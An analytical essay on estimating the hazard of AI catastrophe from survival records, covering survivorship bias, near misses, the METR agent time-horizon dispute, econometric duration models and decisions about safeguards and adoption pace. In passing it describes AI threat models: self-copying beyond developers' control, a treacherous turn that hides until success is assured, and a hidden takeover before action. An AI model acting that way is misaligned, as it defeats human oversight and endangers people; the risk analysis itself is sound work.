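The results are similar if the step becomes more likely over time or is split into several stages, unless early success is almost impossible. The exception is a model in which science always takes a fixed time to develop, such as 200,000 years. Every species with scientists has then survived at least that long, so in this analysis the survival record does not limit the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed time implausible because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

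Thomas thinks the correction is unnecessary even with a fixed schedule, because the correction assumes that humans survived long enough to become scientists and so discards the evidence their survival provides. Except when the schedule is fixed, the two analyses give nearly the same limits.

Other species provide a check that depends much less on human survival. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years, and the highest estimate Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, well within the limits for *Homo sapiens*. Most great apes also show no population crash at the time of the huge Toba eruption 74,000 years ago, though related species should have suffered too if humans had survived it only by luck.

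### Why the limit does not cover AI

The limit applies only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. There was no AI for nearly all of those 200,000 years, so surviving them is no evidence about the dangers of AI. Even the safer world's hazard of 0.005 a year is 70 times the most cautious limit of 1 in 14,000 a year, but it doesn't contradict that limit.

Colliders differ from AI because cosmic rays caused similar collisions long before physicists did. The nearest equivalent for AI is a hostile race of space-colonizing robots, which Tegmark and Bostrom include in their list of dangers. Their limit of about one sterilization per billion years covers machines that arrive from elsewhere, but not machines that people build on Earth.

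Ancient survival can still show how much a new technology would have to change an old risk, though AI has no old risk to serve as a baseline. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that for a natural disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions would have to have raised the risk by a factor of at least 14, or 870 on their strictest limit.

### Which AI catastrophes would leave observers?

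The objection is strongest for extinction, but an irreversible loss of control need not kill everyone. AI systems might take over governments and industry while billions of people lived on, unable to reverse it. Extinction is also difficult to cause because, as the review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) points out, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all humans across a wide range of environments and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

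If some catastrophes leave survivors who know what happened, observing no catastrophe is informative even for someone who refuses to count their own existence as evidence. The next table shows the probability such a person would assign to the dangerous world after thirty safe years, if they started at even odds.

| Share of catastrophes that leave observers | Probability of the dangerous world |
|---|---|
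| None | 50% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 50% | 9% |
| All | 5.5% |

If half of all catastrophes would leave observers, the objection that only survivors can observe survival makes little difference. Nobody knows the true share, and it could be lower if the hazard is high.

A hidden loss of control raises a separate problem. If misaligned systems had already secured their position but had not yet acted on it, people would wrongly record another safe year. That error would not come from survivorship, so neither Thomas's argument nor any other view of self-location would correct it.

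### Near misses and lesser disasters

Near misses leave observers alive by definition, so both sides of the dispute can count them as evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that both worlds have ten near misses for every catastrophe. Near misses then happen about once a year in the dangerous world and once every twenty years in the safer one. After three years without a catastrophe, the probability that we are in the dangerous world depends mostly on how many near misses there were.

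| Near misses in 3 years | Counting survival as evidence | Ignoring survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 5% |
| 1 | 47% | 54% |
| 2 | 95% | 96% |

By itself, three years of survival lowered the probability only to 43 percent. Near misses are more informative because they are ten times as common, and the objection that only survivors can observe survival hardly changes the result.

The hazard can be estimated by multiplying the rate of near misses by their lethality, the chance that each becomes a catastrophe. Thomas's argument implies that the record is a fair guide to the rate, but he assumes that the lethality is known. The general model of Ćirković and colleagues treats it as unknown. If every lethality from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first, its expected value after k survived disasters is 1/(k + 2), which is 20 percent after three and 8 percent after ten. Justifying a low lethality therefore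 requires understanding how each incident could have got worse.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make a calculation of this kind for the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. President Kennedy thought the chance of nuclear war was between a third and a half. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious upper limit on natural risk. Both inputs are guesses, but the crisis is evidence of danger in a year that would count as safe in a simple survival record.

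For AI, a near miss might be a system that copied itself beyond its developers' control before they shut it down. The ratio of such events to catastrophes is unknown and may differ between the dangerous world and the safer one. If the main danger is a treacherous turn, a capable system would avoid attempts that might fail and alert people, so the dangerous world could have as few near misses as the safer one.

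## Can data tell a falling hazard from a mixture of constant ones?

When a hazard curve falls, either each unit is getting safer or the more dangerous units are dropping out first. In 2025 and 2026, researchers argued over which of these explains a falling curve for AI agents, meaning AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The failures were ordinary ones, such as a program that doesn't work, and none resembled a catastrophe. But the dispute shows that the two explanations are hard to separate even with tens of thousands of observations, and it shows what kind of data can separate them.

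### The dispute over AI agents

The data come from METR, a research non-profit that gives software tasks to AI agents and times human engineers on the same tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that engineers typically made about four attempts at each task, and that METR averages the times of the successful attempts to get the task's "human time". METR uses an expert's figure instead for 29 percent of the tasks. It summarises each AI model by its time horizon, which is the human time of tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing.

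Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant hazard explains these results fairly well. In his model, an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Its time horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. One would expect this if long tasks are chains of subtasks and failing any one of them ruins the whole. The model predicts that an agent will complete 80 percent of tasks that are about a third as long as its time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time, had a time horizon of 59 minutes and completed 80 percent of tasks that were 15 minutes long. That ratio is about a quarter, which was within the margin of error of the prediction.

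Human results did not fit the constant-hazard model. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so the model predicts that they would complete only 0.4 percent of twelve-hour tasks (Ord gives 6.25 percent, apparently a slip). They completed more than 20 percent. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their own mistakes, or that the data mixed people of different ability. In a footnote, he raised a similar possibility for AI agents. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, the hazard for the whole set of tasks will fall even if it is constant within each task.

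In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) reports that the fitted shape parameter k was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and near 0.37 for humans. A k below 1 means a falling hazard. The next table shows what these values imply for three agents that all have a one-hour time horizon.

| Human time of the task | Success if k = 1 | Success if k = 0.6 | Success if k = 0.37 |
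|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 94% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

A lower k helps on long tasks and hurts on short ones.

Hamilton's results led Ord to withdraw the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), mainly because k was significantly below 1 for every model. He added that newer models had a lower hazard throughout a task but about the same k as older ones.

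### Two curves, one set of data

METR does not use a Weibull curve. It uses a log-logistic one, in which the success rate is

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the time horizon and β determines how steeply success declines. According to Ord, Hamilton found that the two curves fit the data about equally well, with the log-logistic slightly ahead. Yet the Weibull's estimate of the task length that an agent can complete with 99 percent reliability is only a twentieth of the log-logistic's. Ord slightly favours the Weibull because it seemed more plausible to him in advance, but he says that the data do not settle the matter.

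The curves nearly match in the middle, where METR has plenty of both successes and failures, and differ at the ends, where it has few observations. If k is 0.6, the Weibull predicts about 6 percent failures at the task length where the log-logistic predicts 1 percent, so a few hundred runs on very short tasks should show which is closer. But curves that match for failures that happen once in a hundred runs can still differ for failures that happen once in a million, and checking those would take millions of runs. Researchers are even less able to measure the hazard of catastrophe by counting events.

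Extrapolating over calendar time has the same weakness. Jonas Moss's *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to the rise in time horizons and finds that they match the existing data equally well. The 95 percent interval for when AI reaches a time horizon of 125 years runs from June 2031 to October 2033 with a linear trend, and from July 2028 to March 2032 with a quadratic one.

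### Why one curve cannot settle the question

In November 2026 Zhao (not the Zhao who studied self-driving cars) objected that Hamilton's curves cannot show whether hazards fall within a task. METR tests each task at only one length, so the curve's points at ten minutes and eight hours come from different tasks, and nobody observed how an agent's hazard changed during a single task. The falling curve could therefore come from differences between tasks, as in Proschan's pooled air conditioner records. When Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard but differed in difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53.

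Even a rising hazard within each task can produce the same curve. Zhao gives each task an unobserved difficulty Z, a frailty that multiplies its cumulative hazard. An agent then completes a task of length t with probability

p = e^(−Z × (t/s)^k),

where s sets the time scale and k is now the shape within each task. Because mixing tasks of unequal difficulty always lowers the slope of the overall hazard, a falling curve can hide a within-task hazard that is falling more slowly, constant or rising, but not one that falls more steeply than the curve itself. If the fitted curve has a Weibull shape of 0.6, the within-task k is at least 0.6, and it could be 1 or 3 if the tasks differ enough.

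The lower limit on k is κ, the shape of the fitted Weibull curve. If u stands for (t/s)^k, the overall success rate is the average of e^(−Zu). As u rises from zero, this average at first falls at a rate equal to the average of Z. The fitted curve has the form e^(−c × u^(κ/k)), where c is a constant. If κ were larger than k, this curve would start out flat, so the average of Z would be zero and no task would ever fail. If κ is no larger than k, a known distribution of Z produces the curve exactly.

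The same limit holds for METR's curve, with β in place of κ. A quick test is to divide the task length at 80 percent success by the length at 50 percent. If the ratio is a quarter or less, β is at most 1 and a mixture of constant hazards remains possible. Above a quarter, the model implies a hazard that rises within tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lengths of 15 and 59 minutes give a ratio of 0.254, which is too close to a quarter to distinguish the two cases.

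### What repeated runs add

METR ran most agents on the same task several times, and Zhao shows that these repeats contain the missing information. Two independent runs of a task both succeed with probability p², which is

e^(−2Z × (t/s)^k) = e^(−Z × (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k).

The right-hand side is the chance that a single run succeeds on an equally difficult task that is 2^(1/k) times as long. This holds for every difficulty, so it also holds for the average over tasks. The curve for the rate of double success is therefore the single-run curve shifted along the time axis, and k can be calculated from the size of the shift.

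If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task are as risky as one run of a two-hour task, so the shift is one doubling of task length. If the hazard falls during a task, the second run repeats the dangerous beginning, so the shift is larger than one doubling. If the hazard rises, the second run restarts at the lower early hazard, so the shift is smaller than one doubling.

The next table shows this for an agent with a time horizon of one hour and a β of 0.8.

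| Hazard within each task | One run of a one-hour task succeeds | Two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.8) | 50% | 33% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 50% | 36% |
| Rising (k = 2) | 50% | 43% |

If the hazard rises more steeply within tasks, the tasks must differ more in difficulty to produce the same single-run curve, and two runs of the same task will more often have the same outcome. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's count from METR's data, in which all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent expected if runs were independent.

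### The reanalysis of METR's data

Zhao applied the method to METR's two public data releases, TH1.0 (170 tasks and about 41,600 runs) and TH1.1 (228 tasks and about 24,000 runs). The releases share 155 tasks, so TH1.1 is not an independent check on TH1.0. He reports 1/k, the number of doublings in the shift. The hazard is falling if 1/k is above 1 and rising if it is below 1.

No model in either release had a 95 percent interval for 1/k entirely above 1. The data therefore provide no evidence that hazards fall within tasks, though Zhao notes that they do not rule it out.

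For the strongest models, those with time horizons of at least 100 minutes, many intervals lay entirely below 1. The next table counts them.

| Runs or tasks used | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that METR timed engineers on | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | no estimate possible | 0 of 6 |

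Estimates of k in TH1.0 based on pairs from different batches ranged from 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.1 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which would be a steep rise. But the intervals are wide, with the one for Claude Opus 4.5 running from about 1.3 to 6.

The result for TH1.1 is much more fragile. Nine of ten models pass when Zhao combines tasks with measured human times and tasks with estimated ones, but none passes on either kind alone. This is partly because smaller samples widen the intervals, but the estimates also change. The median 1/k across all eligible models is 0.66 for the combined tasks, 0.78 for those with measured times and 0.98 for those with estimated times, though the last figure covers fewer models. Zhao suggests that errors in the human times or differences between the types of task could be responsible, but cannot say which.

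All of these results rest on assumptions that METR's data cannot verify.

- Runs of the same task have to be independent once its difficulty is fixed. If runs launched together share a faulty server, they will agree too often and the hazard will seem to rise. In one of Zhao's examples, a correlation of 0.1 between runs lowers the estimate of 1/k from 0.5 to 0.37. Comparing runs from different batches removes this problem unless the fault lasts from one batch to the next.
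- The spread of difficulty has to be the same for short tasks as for long ones.
- METR's reruns must not favour hard or easy tasks in a way that changes with task length. If agents' likely failures were the tasks METR reran most, a true 1/k of 1 would appear as 1.14.
- The log-logistic curve has to describe the single-run success rate. The conclusion that a hazard is not falling does not require the Weibull formula, but it does require this.

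Using k to describe what happens during a task also assumes that a task that takes a human an hour behaves like the first hour of a longer one. METR never tests a task at two lengths, so nobody knows whether this is true. If it is false, a k above 1 could just mean that difficulty for AI grows faster than human time. For example, if a task that takes a human twice as long gives an AI agent four times as many chances to fail, k would be 2 even if the hazard per chance were constant.

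Nguyen and Fithian give a reason to take that possibility seriously. They estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI and found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises steadily outside that range. Human time is therefore an uneven measure of how likely AI is to fail. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

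Ord's conclusion that hazards fall within tasks no longer has good support, because it relied on a curve that cannot show this. The opposite conclusion has some support for five models in one release. Zhao proposes an experiment that could provide better evidence, in which researchers run agents repeatedly on nested versions of the same task, such as its first ten minutes, its first hour and the whole task.

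### How economists separate the two

Economists have faced this problem in unemployment data. People who have been out of work for a long time are less likely to find a job in the coming week than people who have just lost one. Long unemployment may itself reduce a person's chances, or the people with the best chances may find jobs first. Economists call the first effect true duration dependence and the second spurious duration dependence.

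In 1980 Lancaster and Nickell argued that a falling hazard and a mixture of constant ones were indistinguishable in the standard model, in which every influence multiplies the hazard. In *True and Spurious Duration Dependence* (1982), Elbers and Ridder proved that the model can distinguish them if it includes an observed characteristic that affects the hazard.

In an invented example, units belong to one of two visible groups, and those in group B have twice the hazard of otherwise similar units in group A. The observed hazard in group A falls as 1/(20 + t). This could be because every unit's hazard falls that way, or because each unit has a constant hazard and these vary according to the gamma frailty used earlier (a = 1, b = 20). The observed hazard in group B differs between the two cases, even though group A's is the same.

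| Time | Group A, either explanation | Group B, true fall | Group B, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0091 |

If individual hazards are really falling, group B's hazard stays at twice group A's. If the fall comes from a mixture of constant hazards, that ratio shrinks over time, as Vaupel and Missov's result on gamma frailty predicts.

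The method fails if the hidden differences are too extreme. Some mixtures of constant hazards have an infinite average hazard because a few units are extremely frail. One of these gives both groups a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, and group B's hazard stays about 1.5 times group A's at all times. The data would look exactly the same if each unit's hazard were truly falling and group B's were 1.5 times group A's. Such mixtures are relevant here because Zhao's model requires an infinite average difficulty whenever k is larger than β.

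*Identification Results for Duration Models with Multiple Spells* (Honoré, 1993) proves that this restriction on how extreme the hidden differences can be is unnecessary when each unit has repeated spells, such as two periods of unemployment for each person. In the gamma example, a unit whose first spell lasted 5 years starts its second with an expected hazard of 0.08, while one whose first spell lasted 50 years starts at about 0.029. If all units were alike, the length of the first spell would not help predict the second. Honoré's result assumes that the length of one spell does not affect the next, and the restriction is needed again if it does.

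Alvarez, Borovičková and Shimer (2023), in *Decomposing Duration Dependence in a Stopping Time Model*, applied this to Austrian social security records from 1986 to 2007, covering more than a million workers who had at least two spells without a job. The aggregate hazard, the rate at which workers found jobs, peaked after about 10 weeks and then fell. After correcting for who had left, the hazard for the average worker still without a job kept rising until about week 20 and then fell by much less. Between about weeks 10 and 20, then, the aggregate hazard was falling while the typical worker's chances of finding a job were improving. After two years, the departure of the most employable workers had reduced the aggregate hazard by more than 90 percent.

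Alvarez and colleagues also tested whether hidden differences act as a simple multiplier on the hazard. If they did, workers with a longer first spell would have a lower hazard at every point in their second. The records clearly do not fit this pattern. Some workers' hazards differ in timing as well as level. The multiplier assumption may also fail in Zhao's analysis, which gives each task a single multiplier, and in frailty models of catastrophe, which give one to each world.

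### One history, no repeats

Neither method works for AI catastrophe. There are no groups of histories with different observed characteristics, and a catastrophe can happen only once.

In the two-world example, one hypothesis is that humanity is permanently in either the dangerous world or the safer one, with even odds. A rival hypothesis is that there is only one possible world, whose hazard falls along the same curve as the aggregate hazard. Both give the same probability of surviving to any date, so by Bayes' rule no length of survival can change the odds between them. Observing a catastrophe would not change the odds either, because both hypotheses give the same probability to every date on which it could happen.

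A second history from the same world would help tell the two hypotheses apart, for the same reason that a second run of a task does. The probability that both histories survive ten years is 52 percent under the first hypothesis and 43.5 percent under the second. But we have only one history, so any evidence that the hazard has truly fallen has to come from something other than survival.

### Lesser incidents

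Incidents short of catastrophe repeat. Each of a developer's AI models may have several serious faults, which would make the models more like Proschan's aircraft than like humanity's single history. If incidents become rarer as a model stays in use, comparing the gaps between each model's incidents could show whether individual models are improving or the worst ones have been withdrawn.

But developers usually change a model after an incident, so the next gap between incidents comes from a partly different system, and its length may depend on how the last incident went. A long quiet period might also lead a developer to relax its monitoring. This kind of dependence between spells brings back the restrictions in Honoré's result. Records would at least have to include what the developer changed and how heavily people used the model. Even a true fall in incidents would matter for catastrophe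 only if incidents and catastrophes share causes.

### Time to an unsafe output

AI researchers have an advantage over economists because they can restart a model from the same point as often as they like. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) count how many responses a language model gives to the same prompt before it produces an unsafe one, such as a toxic remark, and treat this number as a survival time.

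If responses are independent, each prompt has a constant hazard per response, but the hazard differs between prompts. Pooling prompts produces a spurious fall in the hazard. Suppose 90 percent of prompts lead to an unsafe response one time in ten and the rest one time in a thousand. The pooled hazard is 9 percent for the first response. Among prompts that have produced fifty safe responses in a row, it is only 0.6 percent, although the model has not changed. Researchers can check whether the fall is spurious by continuing to sample each prompt after its first unsafe response. If it is, the later gaps between a prompt's unsafe responses should be about as long as the wait for its first.

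The main difficulty is that unsafe responses from a well-trained model are rare. If a prompt produces one unsafe response in a million, a test of ten responses will almost certainly find none. Davidov and colleagues therefore calculate a lower bound on each new prompt's survival time rather than estimate it exactly, and they guarantee that the bounds hold for a chosen share of prompts, such as 90 percent. They first train a program to predict survival times. Then they test its predictions on other prompts, deciding in advance how many responses to sample for each, and lower the bounds if too many prompts produce an unsafe response earlier than predicted.

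They tested this on a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, using about 30 million responses to 99,442 sentence beginnings from a data set designed to provoke toxic text. Their method came close to the intended 90 percent at every budget they tested, while simpler methods were too cautious or unreliable. The guarantee holds even if one response affects the next, so it could also cover an attacker who changes tactics after each refusal.

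The method is still a poor guide to extreme risks. A 90 percent guarantee allows one prompt in ten to fail before its predicted safe time, and a catastrophe might come from one of those prompts. The guarantee also does not hold within a selected group, so a developer cannot pick the prompts with the longest predicted safe times and rely on it for them. It requires new prompts to resemble the old ones. The toxicity labels are another limitation, because a classifier, not a person, assigned them. Rare failures also take many responses to rule out. By the rule of three, showing that a single prompt's hazard is below one in a million takes about 3 million safe responses, so the entire experiment could have done this for only ten prompts.

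Other studies follow the hazard through a conversation. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) models when nine language models first become inconsistent under adversarial questioning, using 36,951 turns. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) follows agents for up to 20 steps and estimates a separate hazard for each step, so it need not assume a Weibull or any other smooth curve. Unlike METR's data, both record when in an episode the failure happened. But a hazard that falls from turn to turn could still come from mixing easy and hard conversations. Telling a falling hazard within each conversation from such a mixture would require repeated runs from the same opening, or measured features of the conversation that meet Elbers and Ridder's conditions.

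All of these runs take place in the same world, so even a million of them are only one draw from the possible worlds. They can show how prompts differ, but if alignment is harder than people think, it is equally hard in every copy of a model and every repeated prompt.

Such runs can help identify the world only if the worlds would produce different test results. Suppose the dangerous world implies two unsafe responses per thousand and the safer one implies one per thousand. Twenty unsafe responses in 10,000 independent runs would favour the dangerous world by about 48 to 1, whereas three years of survival favour the safer one by only 1.3 to 1. The test looks far more informative only because the example assumes a link between unsafe responses and the hazard of catastrophe. Nobody has measured that link, and more runs of the same test would not reveal it.

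## Which hazard should guide decisions?

For an observer who began with even odds on the two worlds, the aggregate hazard after thirty years without a catastrophe is 0.0102 a year, which is the right number for a forecast. Someone pricing a bet on the coming year should put the risk at about 1 percent, because they cannot learn which world they are in before agreeing on a price.

The aggregate hazard is much less useful for choosing between safety measures. By year 30 the dangerous world has only 5.5 percent of the weight, but it contributes slightly more than half of the aggregate hazard because its hazard is twenty times that of the safer world. Suppose a government can afford only one of two measures. Measure A would halve the hazard if the dangerous world is real, and measure B would halve it if the safer world is real.

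| Reduction in the risk of catastrophe | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|
| Over the next year | 0.25 percentage points | 0.24 percentage points |
| Over the next 50 years | 0.4 percentage points | 9.8 percentage points |

Measures A and B are about equally good over one year, but B is far better over fifty. Even after measure A halves its hazard, the dangerous world has a 92 percent chance of catastrophe within fifty years, so A mostly postpones the catastrophe. Nobody could work this out from the figure of 0.0102. The government needs the hazard within each world, the probability of each world, and an estimate of what each measure would do in each world.

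### Artefact or correct prediction?

Vaupel and Yashin call the falling curve an "artifact" and a "ruse", but Barlow thought an observer was reasoning soundly when their predicted failure rate fell. They agree about the mathematics but are answering different questions.

Vaupel and Yashin's warning against reading a population's curve as an individual's history applies to cavities as well as to former prisoners. New cavities become less frequent with age, perhaps only because the most susceptible tooth surfaces decay first. A dentist can use the observed rate to predict how many fillings a group of forty-year-olds will need next year, but not to judge whether better brushing would help.

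No one has observed a hazard curve for AI catastrophe, so anyone who calculates the aggregate hazard must first assume the hazard within each possible world, and therefore knows whether those hazards are falling. Confusion arises when they report the aggregate without the model, and someone else takes its decline as a sign that AI has become safer.

### Does a true failure rate exist?

The statistician Nozer Singpurwalla doubted that there is a true hazard to discover. In *The failure rate of software* (1995), he argues that it generally makes no mathematical sense to talk about the failure rate of a piece of software, and that where it does, the rate is personal and exists only in the engineer's mind. In later papers, collected in *Integrating Disparate Information* (2009), he similarly argues that the hazard rate of any one-of-a-kind item has no physical reality and expresses an assessor's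 judgment about the item and its environment.

One of these papers, written with Alyson Wilson, explains the difference using bets. Your probability that a machine will survive a mission is the stake p that you would put up to win one unit if it survives, provided you would be equally willing to stake 1 − p to win one unit if it fails. The end of the mission settles the bet. A "chance" is the share of survivors in an infinite series of machines that you judge to be similar. Nobody can observe an infinite series, so nobody can settle a bet about the chance. The concept is still useful, because your probability of survival must equal the average of the possible chances, weighted by how likely you think each one is.

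The aggregate hazard is like a bet that will be settled, since a catastrophe will either happen in the coming year or not. The within-world hazards are like chances, and we do not have even a short series of similar histories from which to estimate them.

Decision-makers may still need within-world hazards even if hazard rates are not physical. Someone who agrees entirely with Singpurwalla can still ask how much they would bet on survival if they knew that alignment was very hard, and how much if they also knew that a certain safeguard was in place. The difference between the two bets is what the safeguard would achieve if alignment were very hard, and comparing them requires no physical hazard rate. Some of the facts that separate the worlds also seem physical enough. Whether a particular AI model would act against its developers if it could succeed is plausibly a fact about the model, even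 if a hazard of "0.10 a year" is not.

His argument is a bigger problem for the hope that assessors will eventually agree on the real hazard. In his view, they have no common quantity to converge on, though their probabilities may move closer together as they share evidence.

### When progress looks like failure

A safety measure can raise the aggregate hazard without making any world more dangerous. Suppose that, at the start, developers adopt a measure that cuts the dangerous world's hazard from 0.10 to 0.05 a year and leaves the safer world's hazard unchanged.

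| Year | Survival without the measure | Survival with it | Aggregate hazard without it | Aggregate hazard with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.0525 | 0.0275 |
| 10 | 66% | 78% | 0.0315 | 0.0225 |
| 20 | 52% | 64% | 0.0174 | 0.0180 |
| 30 | 46% | 54% | 0.0102 | 0.0143 |
| 50 | 39% | 43% | 0.0058 | 0.0093 |

From about year 19, the aggregate hazard is higher with the measure than without it. Of 1,000 histories, 112 dangerous ones reach year 30 with the measure, compared with 25 without it. The 87 extra histories raise the average hazard among the survivors, although each is safer than it would have been without the measure. Even a measure that halved the hazard in both worlds would leave the aggregate hazard in year 30 at 0.0117, still higher than with no measure.

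The hazards in year 30 with and without the measure are a poor way to judge it because they apply to different sets of survivors. The probability of survival from the date of the decision is a fair comparison, and the measure raises it at every later date.

Vaupel and Yashin describe several such cases under the heading "apparent failures of success". In one, half of a population is frail, with a death rate two and a half times that of the rest, and better medicine halves everyone's death rate before age 24. By their formulas, the observed death rate just after 24 is then about 11 percent higher than it would have been without the improvement. Paediatricians seem to be making more progress than the doctors who treat older patients, who seem to be losing ground even though nobody's risk after 24 has changed. A temporary restriction on AI could have the same effect, making the people in charge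 after it ended appear to have made things worse.

In another case, individuals start out robust and become debilitated at a constant rate. If that rate is smaller than the difference between the two groups' death rates, the observed death rate eventually settles at the robust group's death rate plus the rate of becoming debilitated, and no longer depends on the debilitated group's death rate.

In an invented version for AI, the world starts with a hazard of 0.005 a year and becomes vulnerable at a rate of 0.01 a year, perhaps because organisations come to depend on systems they can't switch off. The hazard then rises to 0.10 a year. The next table compares three policies.

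| Policy | Long-run aggregate hazard | Chance of surviving 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.015 | 25% |
| Halve the hazard once vulnerable | 0.015 | 28% |
| Halve the rate of becoming vulnerable | 0.010 | 39% |

Vaupel and Yashin conclude that prevention can be much more effective than mitigation, as it is in this case. But mitigation still raised survival by three percentage points, even though it looks useless when judged by the long-run hazard.

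Sometimes a safety measure that seems to have failed really has. Vaupel and Yashin point out that a cure for lung cancer might lead more people to smoke, although smoking would still damage their hearts. Suppose halving the hazard of the vulnerable condition made people careless enough to enter it at a rate of 0.015 a year instead of 0.01. The long-run hazard would rise to 0.020, and the chance of surviving a century would fall to 20 percent. The aggregate hazard can therefore rise after a safety measure either because the measure saved dangerous worlds or because it backfired. To tell which happened, we need to know the hazard in each condition and the rate of movement between them.

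### Relaxing safeguards

A falling aggregate hazard does not by itself justify relaxing safeguards, because survival changes what an observer should believe about the danger without changing the danger.

The danger also depends on the safeguards in use. As Singpurwalla notes, a poor item in a mild environment can have a lower hazard than a good item in a harsh one. Years of safe operation under strict controls are evidence about AI and the controls together, and much weaker evidence about AI without them. Suppose removing the controls in year 30 would multiply the hazard by ten in the dangerous world and leave it unchanged in the safer world. The aggregate hazard would jump from 0.0102 to 0.059 a year, higher than before the thirty safe years.

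A good argument on the other side is that precautions cost money and delay benefits, so a change in belief can rightly change which of them are worth having. A measure that halves the dangerous world's hazard removes 0.025 a year from the aggregate hazard at the start, but only 0.0027 by year 30. If the measure was barely worth adopting at first, it is no longer worth keeping. Keeping it because the dangerous world's hazard has not changed would ignore the evidence that we are probably not in that world.

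The same evidence makes other precautions more valuable. A measure that halves the hazard in the safer world reduces the expected hazard by 0.00125 a year at the start and by 0.0024 a year by year 30, almost twice as much. Thirty years without a catastrophe are therefore a reason to spend less on protection against the dangerous world and more on the smaller risks in the safer one.

Three safe years justify far less, because the measure against the dangerous world has by then lost only 14 percent of its value. The starting belief matters too. Someone who was 90 percent confident of the dangerous world should still give it a 34 percent probability after thirty safe years. The measure would then remove 0.017 a year, about six times as much as for the observer who began at even odds.

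### Learning about harm while adopting

Society can adopt a technology gradually and adjust the pace as it learns. Economists have recently modelled this choice of pace for AI, and their advice depends mainly on where the learning comes from.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. In their example, the technology has a 20 percent chance of leading to a disaster, at a hazard of 0.05 a year, and an 80 percent chance of never doing so. If the disaster comes, every sector using the technology suffers damage, and half of those sectors cannot switch back.

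The aggregate hazard starts at 0.01 a year and falls with each year that passes without a disaster. A sector should adopt the technology once its gain from doing so exceeds the aggregate hazard times its expected loss from being unable to switch back. Under this formula, at the lower of the two growth rates considered, no sector adopts for the first 18 years, and adoption is complete after about 43. If no sector could ever switch back, full adoption would take about 54 years.

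A faster-growing technology should spread even more slowly, taking almost 60 years in their example. Its potential damage grows with its power, and a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The spread is this slow partly because they assume the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so the first adopters would gain nothing.

The planner in this model can use the aggregate hazard to guide decisions because adoption does not affect it. The disaster is equally likely to arrive whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do, so society can learn by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman think this assumption is reasonable for many kinds of misuse, which people could recognise before the technology becomes widespread. The assumption does not fit a loss of control over AI, which can happen only after someone builds the systems that would cause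 it.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that harms come to light only through use. The model has two periods, and wider adoption in the first makes any harm more likely to show up before the second. As an invented example, suppose that in each period full adoption brings a benefit of 1 and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4, and that the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Without learning, the planner should adopt only if the probability of harm is below 25 percent.

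If adoption is reversible, the chance to learn is a reason to adopt faster. A planner who puts the probability of harm at 35 percent should adopt fully, accepting an expected loss of 0.4 in the first period for a 65 percent chance of a benefit worth 0.9 in the second. If adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn is a reason for both optimists and mild pessimists to adopt partially. At a 20 percent probability of harm, the planner should adopt about 69 percent instead of fully. At 27 percent, the best level is about 45 percent, when without learning it would be zero.

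Gans also considers "lab learning", in which researchers find harms without releasing the technology. Lab learning is never a reason to adopt faster, and it is a reason to delay if adoption is irreversible and the planner is optimistic. He warns that researchers in laboratories may miss harms that depend on how people respond to AI, such as students losing motivation.

His argument for speed concerns harms like job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a regulator can observe and then limit. If the first sign of harm is the catastrophe itself, the regulator has no chance to respond, and finding out early loses its main benefit.

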